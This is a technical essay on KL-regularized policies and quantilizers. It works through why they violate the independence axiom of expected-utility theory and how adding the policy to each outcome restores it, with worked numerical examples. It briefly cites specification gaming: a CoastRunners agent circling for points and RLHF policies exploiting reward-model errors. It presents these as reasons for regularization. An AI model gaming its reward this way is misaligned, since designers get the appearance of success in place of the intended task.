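# Redescribing outcomes so that regularized policies count as expected-utility maximization

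## What are regularized policies, and what does expected-utility maximization require?

A regularized policy is a rule for choosing actions that trades reward against closeness to some reference way of behaving. Such a rule often prefers choosing at random to taking its best action. Given one action that scores well and another that scores badly, its objective ranks a weighted random choice between the two above taking the good one for certain. That preference looks irrational under expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, because the theory values a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, which never exceeds the utility of the best prize. Including the odds in the description of each outcome seems to remove the conflict. "The good action, at 73 percent" and "the good action, for certain" are then different prizes, and an agent may prefer the first.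 Whether this redescription is sound, or so permissive that it would excuse any behavior, depends on how these policies work and on what exactly the theory requires.

### Policies and the KL penalty

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a function that gives the probability of each action in each state, or situation. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions produced by running the policy. Where there is only one choice to make, a policy is a list of probabilities that sum to one. Language models can fit this simple case. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action, though one can also treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as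 a separate action.

The base policy, pi0, is the reference distribution. For a language model, it is often the model before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good outputs. For a game-playing program, it might be how humans play. The proxy reward, r, is the score the designer can specify, which may differ from what the designer wants. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and maximized its score by circling on the spot to hit the same boost, without completing the race.

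To say how far a policy has moved from the base policy, one needs a measure of distance between distributions. The usual choice is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler):

KL(pi, pi0) = sum over actions x of pi(x) ln( pi(x) / pi0(x) )

The KL divergence of a new policy from the base policy is the average logarithm of the ratio between each action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the base policy, weighted by the new policy's probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, positive when they differ anywhere, and infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that the base policy never takes.

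The KL-regularized objective charges a price for this distance:

J(pi) = E[r(x)] − beta KL(pi, pi0)

The expectation is over actions x that the policy pi samples. The penalty weight beta, a positive number, sets how much reward one nat of divergence costs. The best policy has a closed form:

pi*(x) = pi0(x) exp( r(x) / beta ) / Z

The formula multiplies each action's probability under the base policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's reward, then rescales by the constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. A very large beta leaves the base policy almost unchanged, while a beta near zero puts nearly all the probability on the highest-reward actions.

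The proof is short. Take logarithms in the formula for pi* and solve for the reward: r(x) = beta ln( pi*(x) / pi0(x) ) + C, where C = beta ln Z. Substitute that into J. The terms in pi0 cancel, and what remains is

J(pi) = C − beta KL(pi, pi*)

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the result in this form. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so pi* is the unique maximizer, and any other policy falls short of it by beta times that policy's KL divergence from pi*. The maximum value is therefore the constant C. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes C as beta ln E[exp(r/beta)], with the expectation under the base policy, so it can be estimated from samples of the base policy alone.

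The exponential factor is never zero, so pi* gives positive probability to every action that the base policy might take. If there are at least two such actions, pi* randomizes among them and is strictly better than taking any one of them for certain.

### Example A: two actions and a KL penalty

In a simple example, two actions, a and b, have rewards 1 and 0. The base policy chooses each with probability 1/2, and beta is 1. The formula multiplies a's weight by e (about 2.718) and leaves b's weight unchanged, so the optimal policy chooses a with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.731. Its regularized value is ln((e + 1)/2), or about 0.620.

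| Policy | Expected reward | KL from base (nats) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| a with probability 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| Base policy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always b | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |

Always choosing the better action scores only 0.307, which is worse than leaving the base policy unchanged. Compared with the optimal policy, it raises expected reward by 0.269 but increases the penalty by 0.582 nats.

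Moving the penalty inside the expectation gives J(pi) = E[ r(x) − beta ln( pi(x) / pi0(x) ) ]. This looks like an expected utility, with the bracket as the utility of action x. But an ordinary utility function gives each outcome one number regardless of its probability, and the bracket depends on pi(x), the policy's own probability of x. Under the optimal policy pi*, taking a is worth 1 − ln(0.731/0.5) = 0.620, while under the policy that always takes a, it is worth 0.307. Under pi*, b is also worth 0.620, because the bracket equals C for every action.

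Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective and proved that regularized reinforcement learning can rank policies in a way that four of the others cannot. One of the four is the reward machine, in which the reward for a step may depend on a finite memory of earlier steps. The regularization penalty therefore cannot always be rewritten as an ordinary reward.

### Why designers regularize, and how far they still do

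The main reason to penalize distance from the base policy is that the reward is an imperfect proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict which responses people like, and its predictions serve as the reward. A policy that maximizes this reward alone may exploit errors in the predictions, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and staying close to the base policy limits the damage. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) adds that the penalty also guards against the model's language drifting and the model forgetting earlier skills.

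How much current training fits the formula is less clear. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "nearly all RLHF practice" for language models adopts the objective J. Training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, has since become the dominant way to improve reasoning, and it fits the formula less closely. Brantley and colleagues keep the penalty when they train models on mathematics, but they set beta to 0.001 in the main stage. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the optimal policy multiplies the base policy's probability ratio between any correct answer and any wrong one by e to the power 1000. The penalty therefore barely restrains the choice between right and wrong answers. It still affects how probability is spread among the correct answers, because actions with equal rewards keep the ratio that the base policy gave them.

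By June 2026, practitioners did not always include the explicit penalty, according to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026). The paper still includes it in its theory because training starts at the base policy and rarely runs to convergence, so the model tends to stay near its starting point even without an explicit penalty.

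Other work criticizes the penalty or changes the policy it is measured from. *ARMOR* (2026) examines long training runs and traces a weakness to the direction of the divergence. The penalty discourages a policy from doing what the base policy rarely does, but adds little when the policy stops doing things the base policy does often. In Example A, the divergence used in the penalty is only 0.693 nats for a policy that always takes a, whereas the divergence measured the other way, from the base policy to this policy, is infinite because it never takes b. A model can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty, and raising beta as far as 1 only penalizes every deviation alike. Zhang's method, from September 2026, keeps a KL penalty but measures it from the copy of the model that generated the training data, typically a slightly older checkpoint, so the reference point moves as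 training goes on.

These research papers do not establish how the large developers train their flagship models. The objective with a fixed base policy is best read as an exact description of some current training and an idealization of much other training.

### Quantilizers

A designer can also put a hard limit on departure from the base policy instead of a penalty. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known version, the quantilizer, in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q of the base policy, measured by probability rather than by number of actions. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, samples from the top tenth of the base policy's probability.

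Carey's exact rule assigns probability pi0(x)/q to each action above the cut-off, the remaining probability to the action at the cut-off, and zero to every action below it. When q = 1, the quantilizer is the base policy. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions the base policy might take.

Example B has four actions, equally likely under the base policy, with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 10, and q = 1/2. The top half of the base policy consists of the actions worth 2 and 10. The quantilizer divides their base probabilities of 1/4 by q, so it picks each with probability 1/2. Its expected reward is 6, compared with 3.25 for the base policy and 10 for the maximizer. If q were 0.4, the action worth 10 would get probability 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, and the action worth 2 would get the remaining 0.375, because only part of its base probability would fall in the top 40%.

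A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the rewards, so replacing the 10 with 1,000 doesn't change its behavior. With a KL penalty, the size of the rewards also matters. For these four rewards and beta = 1, the KL-regularized optimum takes the action worth 10 about 99.95 percent of the time.

The quantilizer is useful because it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's, for any harm that the proxy reward misses. MIRI gives the limits as 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. In example B, suppose the action worth 10 does unseen damage of 20 and the others are harmless. The expected damage is 5 under the base policy, 10 under the quantilizer (exactly at the bound) and 20 under the maximizer. The quantilizer counts as a regularized policy because it earns the most proxy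 reward of all policies that respect the same cap on every action's probability. The cap is also why it randomizes. Always taking the action worth 10 would earn more, but would require a probability of 1 where the cap allows 1/2.

The bound limits harm but doesn't guarantee a net gain. In the last example, with the damage counted, the quantilizer averages −4 and the base policy −1.75. Carey found something similar when he tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, among them a video pinball game, where the proxy reward differed from the true one. He writes in his abstract that quantilization beat the baselines, but the detailed results are more mixed. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than programs that maximized the proxy, but only one of them, with q = 0.01 on a hopping task, clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers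 did somewhat worse than imitation.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The requirements for expected-utility maximization come from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It starts from a set X of outcomes, called the outcome space. A lottery is a probability distribution over X. If L and N are lotteries and p is a probability, then pL + (1 − p)N is the lottery that runs L with probability p and N otherwise. An agent has preferences over lotteries. L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M means that it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M means that it is indifferent between them.

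Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on these preferences, the VNM axioms, are as follows.

- Completeness. The agent can compare any two lotteries: L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity. If L ≽ M ≽ N, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one: there is a p between 0 and 1 with pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
- Independence. A preference survives mixing both sides with a third lottery in equal proportion: for every N and every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

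Independence is the most important axiom, and *Expected-Utility Axioms* also calls it the substitution axiom or sure-thing principle. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails", because the choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then it is between tea and coffee.

According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u that gives each outcome in X a real number, such that

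L ≽ M exactly when sum over x of L(x) u(x) ≥ sum over x of M(x) u(x)

The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Another function v represents the same preferences if and only if v = cu + d for some constants c > 0 and d, so u is unique up to scale and zero point. As with temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, we can meaningfully say that one gap in utility is twice another, but not that one outcome is twice as good as another.

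According to *VNM Theorem*, preferences that obey the axioms "must be representable by maximum-expectation decision making". The agent may or may not compute expectations, and u need not equal the reward r. For example, an agent may value the second unit of reward less than the first and still satisfy every axiom. But no choice of u over the outcomes "a happens" and "b happens" can represent the strict preference for the 0.731 mixture in example A. The mixture's expected utility is a weighted average of the two outcomes' utilities, so it cannot exceed both. The preference therefore violates the independence axiom.

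As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes, von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their theorem to be objective chances. Later theorists often worked with degrees of belief instead. The objective-chance reading suits regularized policies well. According to Stefánsson in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, the theory applies most naturally to choices where the decision-maker knows the relevant probabilities, or sees fit to act as if she did, and a program that samples from its own policy has access to those probabilities.

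The theorem does not restrict what counts as an outcome, so the outcome set X can be any set. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* says only "Let x be an 'outcome'" before turning to probabilities. X could contain the two events "a happens" and "b happens", whole trajectories, or pairs that record an event together with the probability it had. The choice of X determines which preferences count as violations, because under the theory an agent can treat two things differently only if X lists them as separate outcomes. The axioms also apply to every lottery over X, including lotteries that nobody could ever offer, so a richer X requires the agent to have preferences about stranger gambles.

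People care whether an agent satisfies the axioms largely because of coherence arguments. According to these arguments, an agent that violates certain axioms does worse by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay a little for each swap and end up with the item they started with and less money. On this view, capable agents will tend to avoid such losses and so come to act like expected-utility maximizers, though people disagree about whether this would give them goals in any substantial sense.

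## Why does a regularized policy break the axioms when outcomes are only what happens?

When the only outcomes in Example A are "a happens" and "b happens", a policy that takes a with probability t has expected utility

U(t) = t u(a) + (1 − t) u(b)

This expected utility is linear in t, so its maximum is at an endpoint, or everywhere if the line is flat. No mixture of a and b is therefore better than the better of the two. This property, called betweenness, follows from independence. If an agent likes L at least as much as M, independence implies that the preference still holds after both are mixed with L in the same proportion. Mixing L with L gives L, so the agent likes L at least as much as any mixture of L and M.

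### Why J prefers mixtures

The KL-regularized objective J is a curve rather than a straight line. Writing out the logarithm in the penalty gives

J(pi) = sum over x of pi(x) [ r(x) + beta ln pi0(x) ] + beta H(pi)

where H(pi) = −sum over x of pi(x) ln pi(x) is the entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. Entropy is 0 for a certain action and ln 2, or 0.693, for a fair coin.

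The sum in this formula is an ordinary expected utility, in which actions that are rarer under the base policy have lower utility. An agent that maximized the sum alone would never need to randomize. The conflict with the axioms comes entirely from the entropy term. The function −y ln y has second derivative −1/y, which is negative for all positive y, so entropy is strictly concave, which means that a mixture of two different policies has more entropy than the weighted average of their entropies. J is therefore strictly concave too, so the mixture always scores higher than the weighted average of the two policies' scores.

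When a mixture's components are two certain actions, its score exceeds the average of their scores by exactly beta H(t). In Example A, always taking a scores 0.307 and always taking b scores −0.693, which average to −0.193. Choosing between them with a fair coin adds 0.693 to that average, for a score of 0.5. This is higher than the score of either action, so betweenness fails, and therefore independence does too.

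In Example A, a mixture beats both actions only if it takes *a* with a probability above about 35 percent. A mixture that takes *a* with a probability of 20 percent scores 0.007, which is well above the average of its components but below always taking *a*. However low the reward of *b*, some mixture beats both actions, because the slope of −y ln y grows without limit as y approaches zero. Moving a small enough probability from *a* to *b* therefore gains more in entropy than it loses in reward.

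The size of the violation varies a great deal. Since J(pi) = C − beta KL(pi, pi*), always taking a single action x lowers J by beta ln(1/pi*(x)) from its maximum. In Example A, the reduction for action a is ln(1/0.731), or 0.313. With beta at 0.001, as in the mathematics training of Brantley and colleagues, the reduction in Example A would be too small to matter. But a language model may have very many good responses, each with a tiny probability. If the best single response has probability e to the power −100 under the optimal policy, always giving that response lowers J by 0.1 even with this small beta, which is a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

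The same reasoning applies to longer tasks. Over a fixed number of steps without discounting, the expected penalties add up to the KL divergence between the policy's distribution over trajectories and the base policy's, so J is strictly concave in the distribution over trajectories.

### Two equally good actions

Independence fails most clearly when both rewards in Example A are 0. Always taking a and always taking b then each score −0.693, so the agent is indifferent between them. Mixing each policy equally with "always a" leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into a fair coin toss between a and b. Independence therefore requires the agent to be indifferent between always taking a and tossing the coin. But the coin toss matches the base policy, so it incurs no penalty and scores 0. The agent strictly prefers it, even though both actions have the same reward.

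*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes independence as a cancellation law, under which whatever two lotteries have in common drops out of their comparison. "Always a" and the coin share a half chance of a, but it doesn't drop out, because the penalty on it depends on where the other half goes. The penalty on each occurrence of a is ln(1/0.5) = 0.693 when the other half also goes to a, and zero when it goes to b.

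The other three axioms hold in this example. J gives every policy a number, so the agent can compare any two policies and its preferences never form a cycle. J is also continuous in the probabilities, so some mixture of a better and a worse policy matches any policy ranked between them. Continuity depends on the base policy giving each action some probability. If the base policy never takes an action c, any policy that takes c with positive probability has an infinite penalty. Continuity then fails too, because no mixture of a good policy with "always c" can match a policy ranked between them.

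Rescaling J cannot remove the conflict, because the violation concerns which policy ranks higher, and an increasing function of J preserves every ranking. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) draws the general conclusion from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem that an objective cannot be equivalent both to an expected utility and to something that is not an expected utility.

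### Randomizing without a strict preference for it

The axioms allow an agent to randomize. If u(a) = u(b), every mixture of a and b is as good as either action, so an expected-utility maximizer may choose between them at random. But it can't strictly prefer to randomize. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) write in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that when the objective is to maximize expected scalar reward, there is always an optimal policy that doesn't randomize.

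An expected-utility maximizer can also randomize when it is indifferent, so randomizing alone doesn't establish a violation. Suppose both actions have reward 0, and the reward of a then rises to 0.01. An expected-utility maximizer that valued only reward would take a every time, but the regularized agent, with beta = 1, would raise the probability of a only from 50 percent to about 50.25 percent.

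Agents that lack memory or cannot see the whole situation complicate this further. For them, a random policy can be strictly better than every deterministic one that uses only the current observation, as Pitis (2026) notes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. Suppose a robot cannot tell two rooms apart. The exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and a wrong turn leaves the robot where it was. A robot that always turns left never leaves the second room, while one that tosses a coin at every step eventually leaves either.

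This is compatible with expected utility. Tossing one coin at the start to choose between "always left" and "always right" is a mixture of those two policies. Tossing a fresh coin at each step is not, because it produces trajectories that neither policy can produce. Example A has one choice and nothing hidden, so this cannot explain the preference for randomizing there.

### The quantilizer

The quantilizer in Example B tosses a fair coin between the actions worth 2 and 10, even though it could take the 10 for certain.

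To treat this as a preference, we have to say how the quantilizer ranks policies that break its cap of 1/2 on each action. On the natural reading, it ranks them all below the policies that respect the cap. "Always 10" and "always 2" both break the cap, but a fair coin flip between them respects it, so the coin flip ranks above both. Independence forbids ranking a mixture above both of its components, regardless of the two actions' utilities.

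Continuity fails here as well. The coin earns 6, the base policy earns 3.25, and "always 10" ranks below both because it breaks the cap. Continuity requires some mixture of the coin and "always 10" to be exactly as good as the base policy. But adding any amount of "always 10" to the coin raises the probability of that action above 1/2, so every such mixture ranks below the base policy.

Hamidi and Deacon find the same structure in biological goals. An animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk of death within a budget. Mixing in a safe option can bring a risky strategy within that budget, which can reverse a preference. The best policy may be to forage only half the time. They conclude that no scalar reward maximized in expectation can represent such a goal.

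One can also describe the quantilizer as an ordinary expected-reward maximizer with a restricted set of options. It then violates no axiom, because "always 10" is not one of its options. But the restriction comes from the designer's rule, and nothing in the environment prevents the program from taking the action every time. If the options are everything the program could do, it still violates the axioms.

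### Uncertainty about the true reward

Since the proxy reward may be wrong, it is natural to think that uncertainty about the true reward could justify randomizing. Suppose the agent gives probability w_k to each possible reward function r_k. The expected value of a policy is then

sum over k of w_k [ sum over x of pi(x) r_k(x) ] = sum over x of pi(x) [ sum over k of w_k r_k(x) ]

The right-hand side is the expected value of one average reward function. It is linear in the policy's probabilities, so some deterministic policy is still best.

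In Example B, suppose the action worth 10 does hidden damage of 20 with probability c. Its average value is 10 − 20c. If c is below 0.4, the best policy always takes it, and if c is above 0.4, the best policy always takes the action worth 2. At exactly 0.4 the two tie, and the agent may toss a coin but gains nothing by it. Ordinary uncertainty can change which action is best, but it never makes the coin strictly better than both. (Guarding against the worst case instead of averaging does produce a concave objective, as *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) shows.)

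### A proof for utilities over whole trajectories

So far the outcomes have been single actions. Subramani and colleagues proved that even a utility function over entire trajectories, which can reward any pattern of behavior, cannot reproduce the regularized ranking.

They asked of their 17 ways of stating an objective which could express which. One formalism expresses another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. This gives 17 times 17, or 289, ordered pairs, counting each formalism paired with itself, and they settled all of them. They considered only stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend on the current state and nothing earlier. Their definition of regularized reinforcement learning is

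J(pi) = E[ sum over t of gamma^t ( R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) − alpha F[pi(s_t)] ) ]

Here R is the reward for a step, gamma is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and alpha is a real number. F can be any function that turns the policy's action probabilities in a state into a number. It doesn't otherwise depend on the state, so it covers a KL penalty if the base policy is the same in every state. A base policy that varies between states, like a language model's, would need a slightly wider definition of F. The impossibility proof uses only one nontrivial choice, so this restriction doesn't affect it.

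In the proof, an agent in a starting state chooses between two actions, which lead to different trajectories with equal total reward. F is the entropy of the policy, and alpha is positive. Both deterministic policies have zero entropy, so they tie. Any policy that randomizes has positive entropy, so the penalty puts it below them.

Suppose a function f gives each trajectory a utility, with f(A) for the trajectory after the first action and f(B) for the other. A policy that takes the first action with probability p then has expected utility p f(A) + (1 − p) f(B). In the regularized ranking, the two deterministic policies tie with each other and beat the mixture. But if they tie, then f(A) = f(B) and every mixture ties with them, so no f produces that ranking.

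This example penalizes randomness, whereas the KL penalty in Example A encourages it, but the argument works in both cases. With two actions and a uniform base policy, the KL divergence is ln 2 minus the entropy, so penalizing divergence rewards entropy. A mixture of two tied policies then ranks above both. Expected utility cannot reproduce this ranking either, because it is linear in the probabilities and would rank the mixture equal to the two policies.

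The result for utilities over trajectories also covers six of the other formalisms, including ordinary step-by-step rewards and reward machines, because a utility over trajectories can express everything they can. It extends to policies with memory too, because a ranking that is impossible to express over stationary policies remains impossible to express when more policies are added.

A fixed reward can approximate J near a given policy. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers objectives that are nonlinear in how often a policy makes each transition, and approximates them around the current policy with a linear problem. For Example A, the approximation at the fair coin gives a reward of 1 to a and 0 to b, up to a constant. Maximizing this reward means always taking a, which overshoots the optimum. At the optimum, the approximate rewards of a and b are equal, so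 every policy scores the same as the optimal one.

Subramani and colleagues also proved that the regularized value J depends only on the policy's trajectory lottery, the distribution over trajectories that the policy produces. Two policies with the same lottery behave identically in every state that either ever reaches, so they receive the same penalty. J fails to be an expected utility because it combines the trajectory probabilities nonlinearly.

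An agent can violate independence without preferring to randomize. In another of their examples, the agent wants to take one action with probability at least 1/2 and doesn't care how far above 1/2 it goes. It is therefore indifferent between taking that action for certain and flipping a fair coin between it and the alternative, so no mixture is better than its best component. But the agent strictly prefers the desired action to the alternative, so independence requires it to strictly prefer certainty of that action to the coin flip.

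### Are such objectives unreasonable?

In an appendix, Subramani and colleagues connect their results to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. They take an environment with finitely many trajectories and assume that preferences between policies follow from preferences between trajectory lotteries. Every objective they study ranks policies completely and without cycles, so if no utility over trajectories can express a ranking, that ranking must violate continuity or independence. The ranking in Example A satisfies continuity, so it must violate independence.

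They leave open whether regularized objectives are unreasonable because they violate the axioms or whether some reasonable objectives violate them. But they grant that if preferences over trajectory lotteries should satisfy continuity and independence, one may doubt that anything more expressive than a utility function over trajectories is worth having.

The same question arises in work on the reward hypothesis, the claim by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that all goals can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines exactly what this claim presupposes. It starts from preferences over distributions of histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. It assumes that an agent prefers one policy to another when, for every history length from some point onwards, the agent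 prefers the distribution over histories that the first policy produces.

If those preferences satisfy the four VNM axioms, a utility function u over histories exists, and a suitable reward is easy to define from it. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises u. This reward may need to depend on the entire history. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a fixed factor.

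A KL-regularized objective violates independence, so it fails before the fifth axiom matters. Giving the reward function more memory cannot help, because even a utility over whole histories requires independence. Some better-known limits of reward are different. For instance, "take the same action in both rooms" can be hard to express with a reward that depends on one step at a time, but easy to express with a utility over histories. A utility over histories cannot distinguish an action chosen by a coin toss from the same action chosen by a policy that always takes it, since the history of a single choice is the same in both cases.

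Recent work questions this theorem's premises without disputing the theorem. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that rewards are a notation whose meaning comes from the preferences they represent. They describe the rule that ties preferences between policies to preferences between outcomes as a natural choice, but one of several. On this view, someone could take preferences between policies as basic. Those preferences would then no longer have to satisfy independence over histories, though the regularized ranking would still not be an expected utility over histories.

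Pitis studies an entropy bonus, which is what the KL penalty becomes, up to a constant, when the base policy is uniform. He agrees that the bonus violates independence wherever the agent makes a choice, so he applies independence only to chance events in the environment and uses other axioms for the agent's own choices. He interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose. If a random policy and an imposed lottery lead to the same distribution of outcomes, he argues, the agent should like the policy at least as much as the lottery, because an agent that does its own randomizing can still change course.

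Example A shows that J treats randomness in the environment differently from randomness in the agent's own choice. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin and the agent sees the result, taking a on heads and b on tails. The base policy still picks a or b with equal probability whichever way the coin lands, so the agent incurs the full penalty of 0.693 each time and scores −0.193. If the agent randomizes for itself, a and b happen just as often, but it scores 0.5. This is because J averages linearly over the coin the agent observes, and only randomness in the agent's own choice reduces the penalty.

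Pitis's interpretation fits the entropy bonus better than the KL penalty. One of his axioms implies that an extra option never makes the agent worse off. With an entropy bonus, adding b to a menu that contained only a raises the value from 1 to 1.313. With a KL penalty and a base policy that is uniform over the available options, adding b lowers the value from 1 to 0.620, because the agent is now penalized for moving away from b. For the KL case, Pitis states only what the corresponding axiom on choice probabilities would be. His proposal keeps independence for chance events by giving up Bowling and colleagues' assumption that only a policy's distribution over histories matters. If each outcome is instead enlarged to record the probability with which the agent chose it, independence holds for all lotteries, but the lotteries are then over the enlarged outcomes.

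## How is the policy written into the outcome, and does that satisfy the axioms?

We write the policy into the outcome by replacing each outcome x with a pair (x, pi), which records the action taken and the whole policy that produced it. In Example A, "a happened" then splits into infinitely many outcomes, one for each probability that the policy might have given to a. For example, "a, from a policy that always takes a" and "a, from a policy that takes it 73.1 percent of the time" are different outcomes. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows any outcome set, including this one. We worked out the derivation below for this report, and we credit published versions of its parts as they come up.

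Each policy becomes a lottery over pairs. The policy pi gives the pair (x, pi) probability pi(x) and gives probability zero to every pair that contains a different policy. Call this lottery L(pi). There are two natural ways to give the pairs a utility:

U1(x, pi) = r(x) − beta ln( pi(x) / pi0(x) )

U2(x, pi) = r(x) − beta KL(pi, pi0)

U1 penalizes each action by its own log-ratio, so a policy's actions can have different penalties, whereas U2 gives them all the same penalty, the policy's whole divergence from the base policy. U1 is the bracketed expression that was not a utility function over plain actions because it depends on pi(x). Once the outcome includes pi, the expression depends only on the outcome.

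Both functions have expectation J(pi). For U1, weight each pair by its probability and add:

sum over x of pi(x) U1(x, pi) = E[r(x)] − beta sum over x of pi(x) ln( pi(x) / pi0(x) ) = J(pi)

Actions that pi never takes contribute nothing to the sum. For U2, the penalty is the same for every x and the probabilities sum to one, so the average penalty is beta KL(pi, pi0). The total is again J(pi).

Both forms appear in the machine-learning literature. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, rewrite the objective for language models as the expectation of a new reward, which is U1. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, subtract the full divergence at every step, which for a single choice gives U2.

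### Why the axioms now hold

Suppose there are finitely many actions and the base policy gives each of them positive probability. U2 then assigns a real number to every pair, so we can rank all lotteries over pairs by their expected U2, including lotteries that no policy produces. Write E(L) for the expected U2 of a lottery L. The proof needs only the fact that expectations are linear in mixtures: E(pL + (1 − p)N) = pE(L) + (1 − p)E(N).

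- Completeness and transitivity hold because E gives every lottery a real number, and real numbers are ordered.
- Continuity holds because, if E(L) ≥ E(M) ≥ E(N) with E(L) above E(N), setting p = (E(M) − E(N)) / (E(L) − E(N)) makes the mixture of L and N exactly as good as M. If E(L) = E(N), any p will do.
- Independence holds because mixing L and M with the same N changes the gap between them from E(L) − E(M) to p(E(L) − E(M)). Since p is positive, the sign stays the same.

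This is the easy direction of the theorem, and it holds for any real-valued function on any outcome set. Because E(L(pi)) = J(pi), the resulting ranking of policies is exactly the regularized one.

Pairing each action with the policy that produced it removes the violation in Example A. The fair-coin policy scores higher there than always taking a or always taking b, which violated betweenness because, over plain actions, it was an equal mixture of the two. Over pairs, an equal mixture of L(always a) and L(always b) gives a half chance of "a, from always a" and a half chance of "b, from always b". Its expected utility is −0.193, halfway between the two, as betweenness requires. The fair-coin policy gives a half chance each of "a, from a fair coin" and "b, from a fair coin". These two lotteries have no outcome in common, so they can differ in value.

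Someone could physically carry out the lottery worth −0.193 by tossing a coin and installing one of the two deterministic policies depending on how it lands. The agent that watched a coin and took a on heads and b on tails also scored −0.193.

Every pair that a policy produces contains that policy, so in general no mixture of two different policies' lotteries is the lottery of a third policy. This removes the conflict with independence for every regularized objective and raises the worry, discussed next, that it removes too much.

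### Whether the agent is glad to have drawn a

U1 and U2 agree about every policy but not about the actions a policy might draw. For Example A they give these values:

| Policy | Action drawn | Probability | U1 | U2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | a | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Base policy | b | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal policy | a | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.889 |
| Optimal policy | b | 0.269 | 0.620 | −0.111 |
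| a at 90 percent | a | 0.9 | 0.412 | 0.632 |
| a at 90 percent | b | 0.1 | 1.609 | −0.368 |
| Always a | a | 1 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Always a | b | 0 | infinite | −0.693 |

Under the optimal policy, both utilities average 0.620. But an agent with utility U2 would rather have drawn a than b, while an agent with utility U1 doesn't care which it drew.

Rewriting the reward in terms of the optimal policy, as in the proof of its formula, shows where this indifference comes from:

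U1(x, pi) = C − beta ln( pi(x) / pi*(x) )

So U1 equals C for every action when pi is the optimal policy. For any other policy, U1 is higher than C for actions the policy takes less often than the optimal policy does, and lower than C for actions it takes more often. For example, a policy that takes action a 90 percent of the time takes action b too rarely, so U1 is 1.609 for b and 0.412 for a, even though b has a reward of 0.

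There are many more utilities like these. Take any function g(x, pi) whose average under pi is zero, for every pi, and add it to U2. The expectation is still J(pi), so the ranking of policies does not change. U1 is U2 plus a term of this kind, namely beta times the gap between the KL divergence and the log-ratio of the action drawn. Conversely, any two utilities that both average to J(pi) for every policy differ by such a term. One simple family is

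U(x, pi) = J(pi) + k( r(x) − E[r] )

where the expectation is under pi and k is any number. Setting k = 1 gives U2. With k = 0, every outcome is worth the score of the policy that produced it, so the agent cares which policy it runs and not at all what happens. With k = −1, drawing a from the optimal policy is worth 0.351 and drawing b is worth 1.351, so the agent regrets getting the action with the higher reward. All of these agents choose a 73.1 percent of the time.

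This doesn't contradict the theorem, under which utility is unique up to scale and zero point. That uniqueness depends on knowing the agent's preferences over every lottery, and J ranks only one lottery per policy. To tell U1 from U2, we would have to know whether the agent prefers "a, from the optimal policy" for certain to "b, from the optimal policy" for certain. No policy can offer either of those, because the optimal policy produces neither a nor b for certain.

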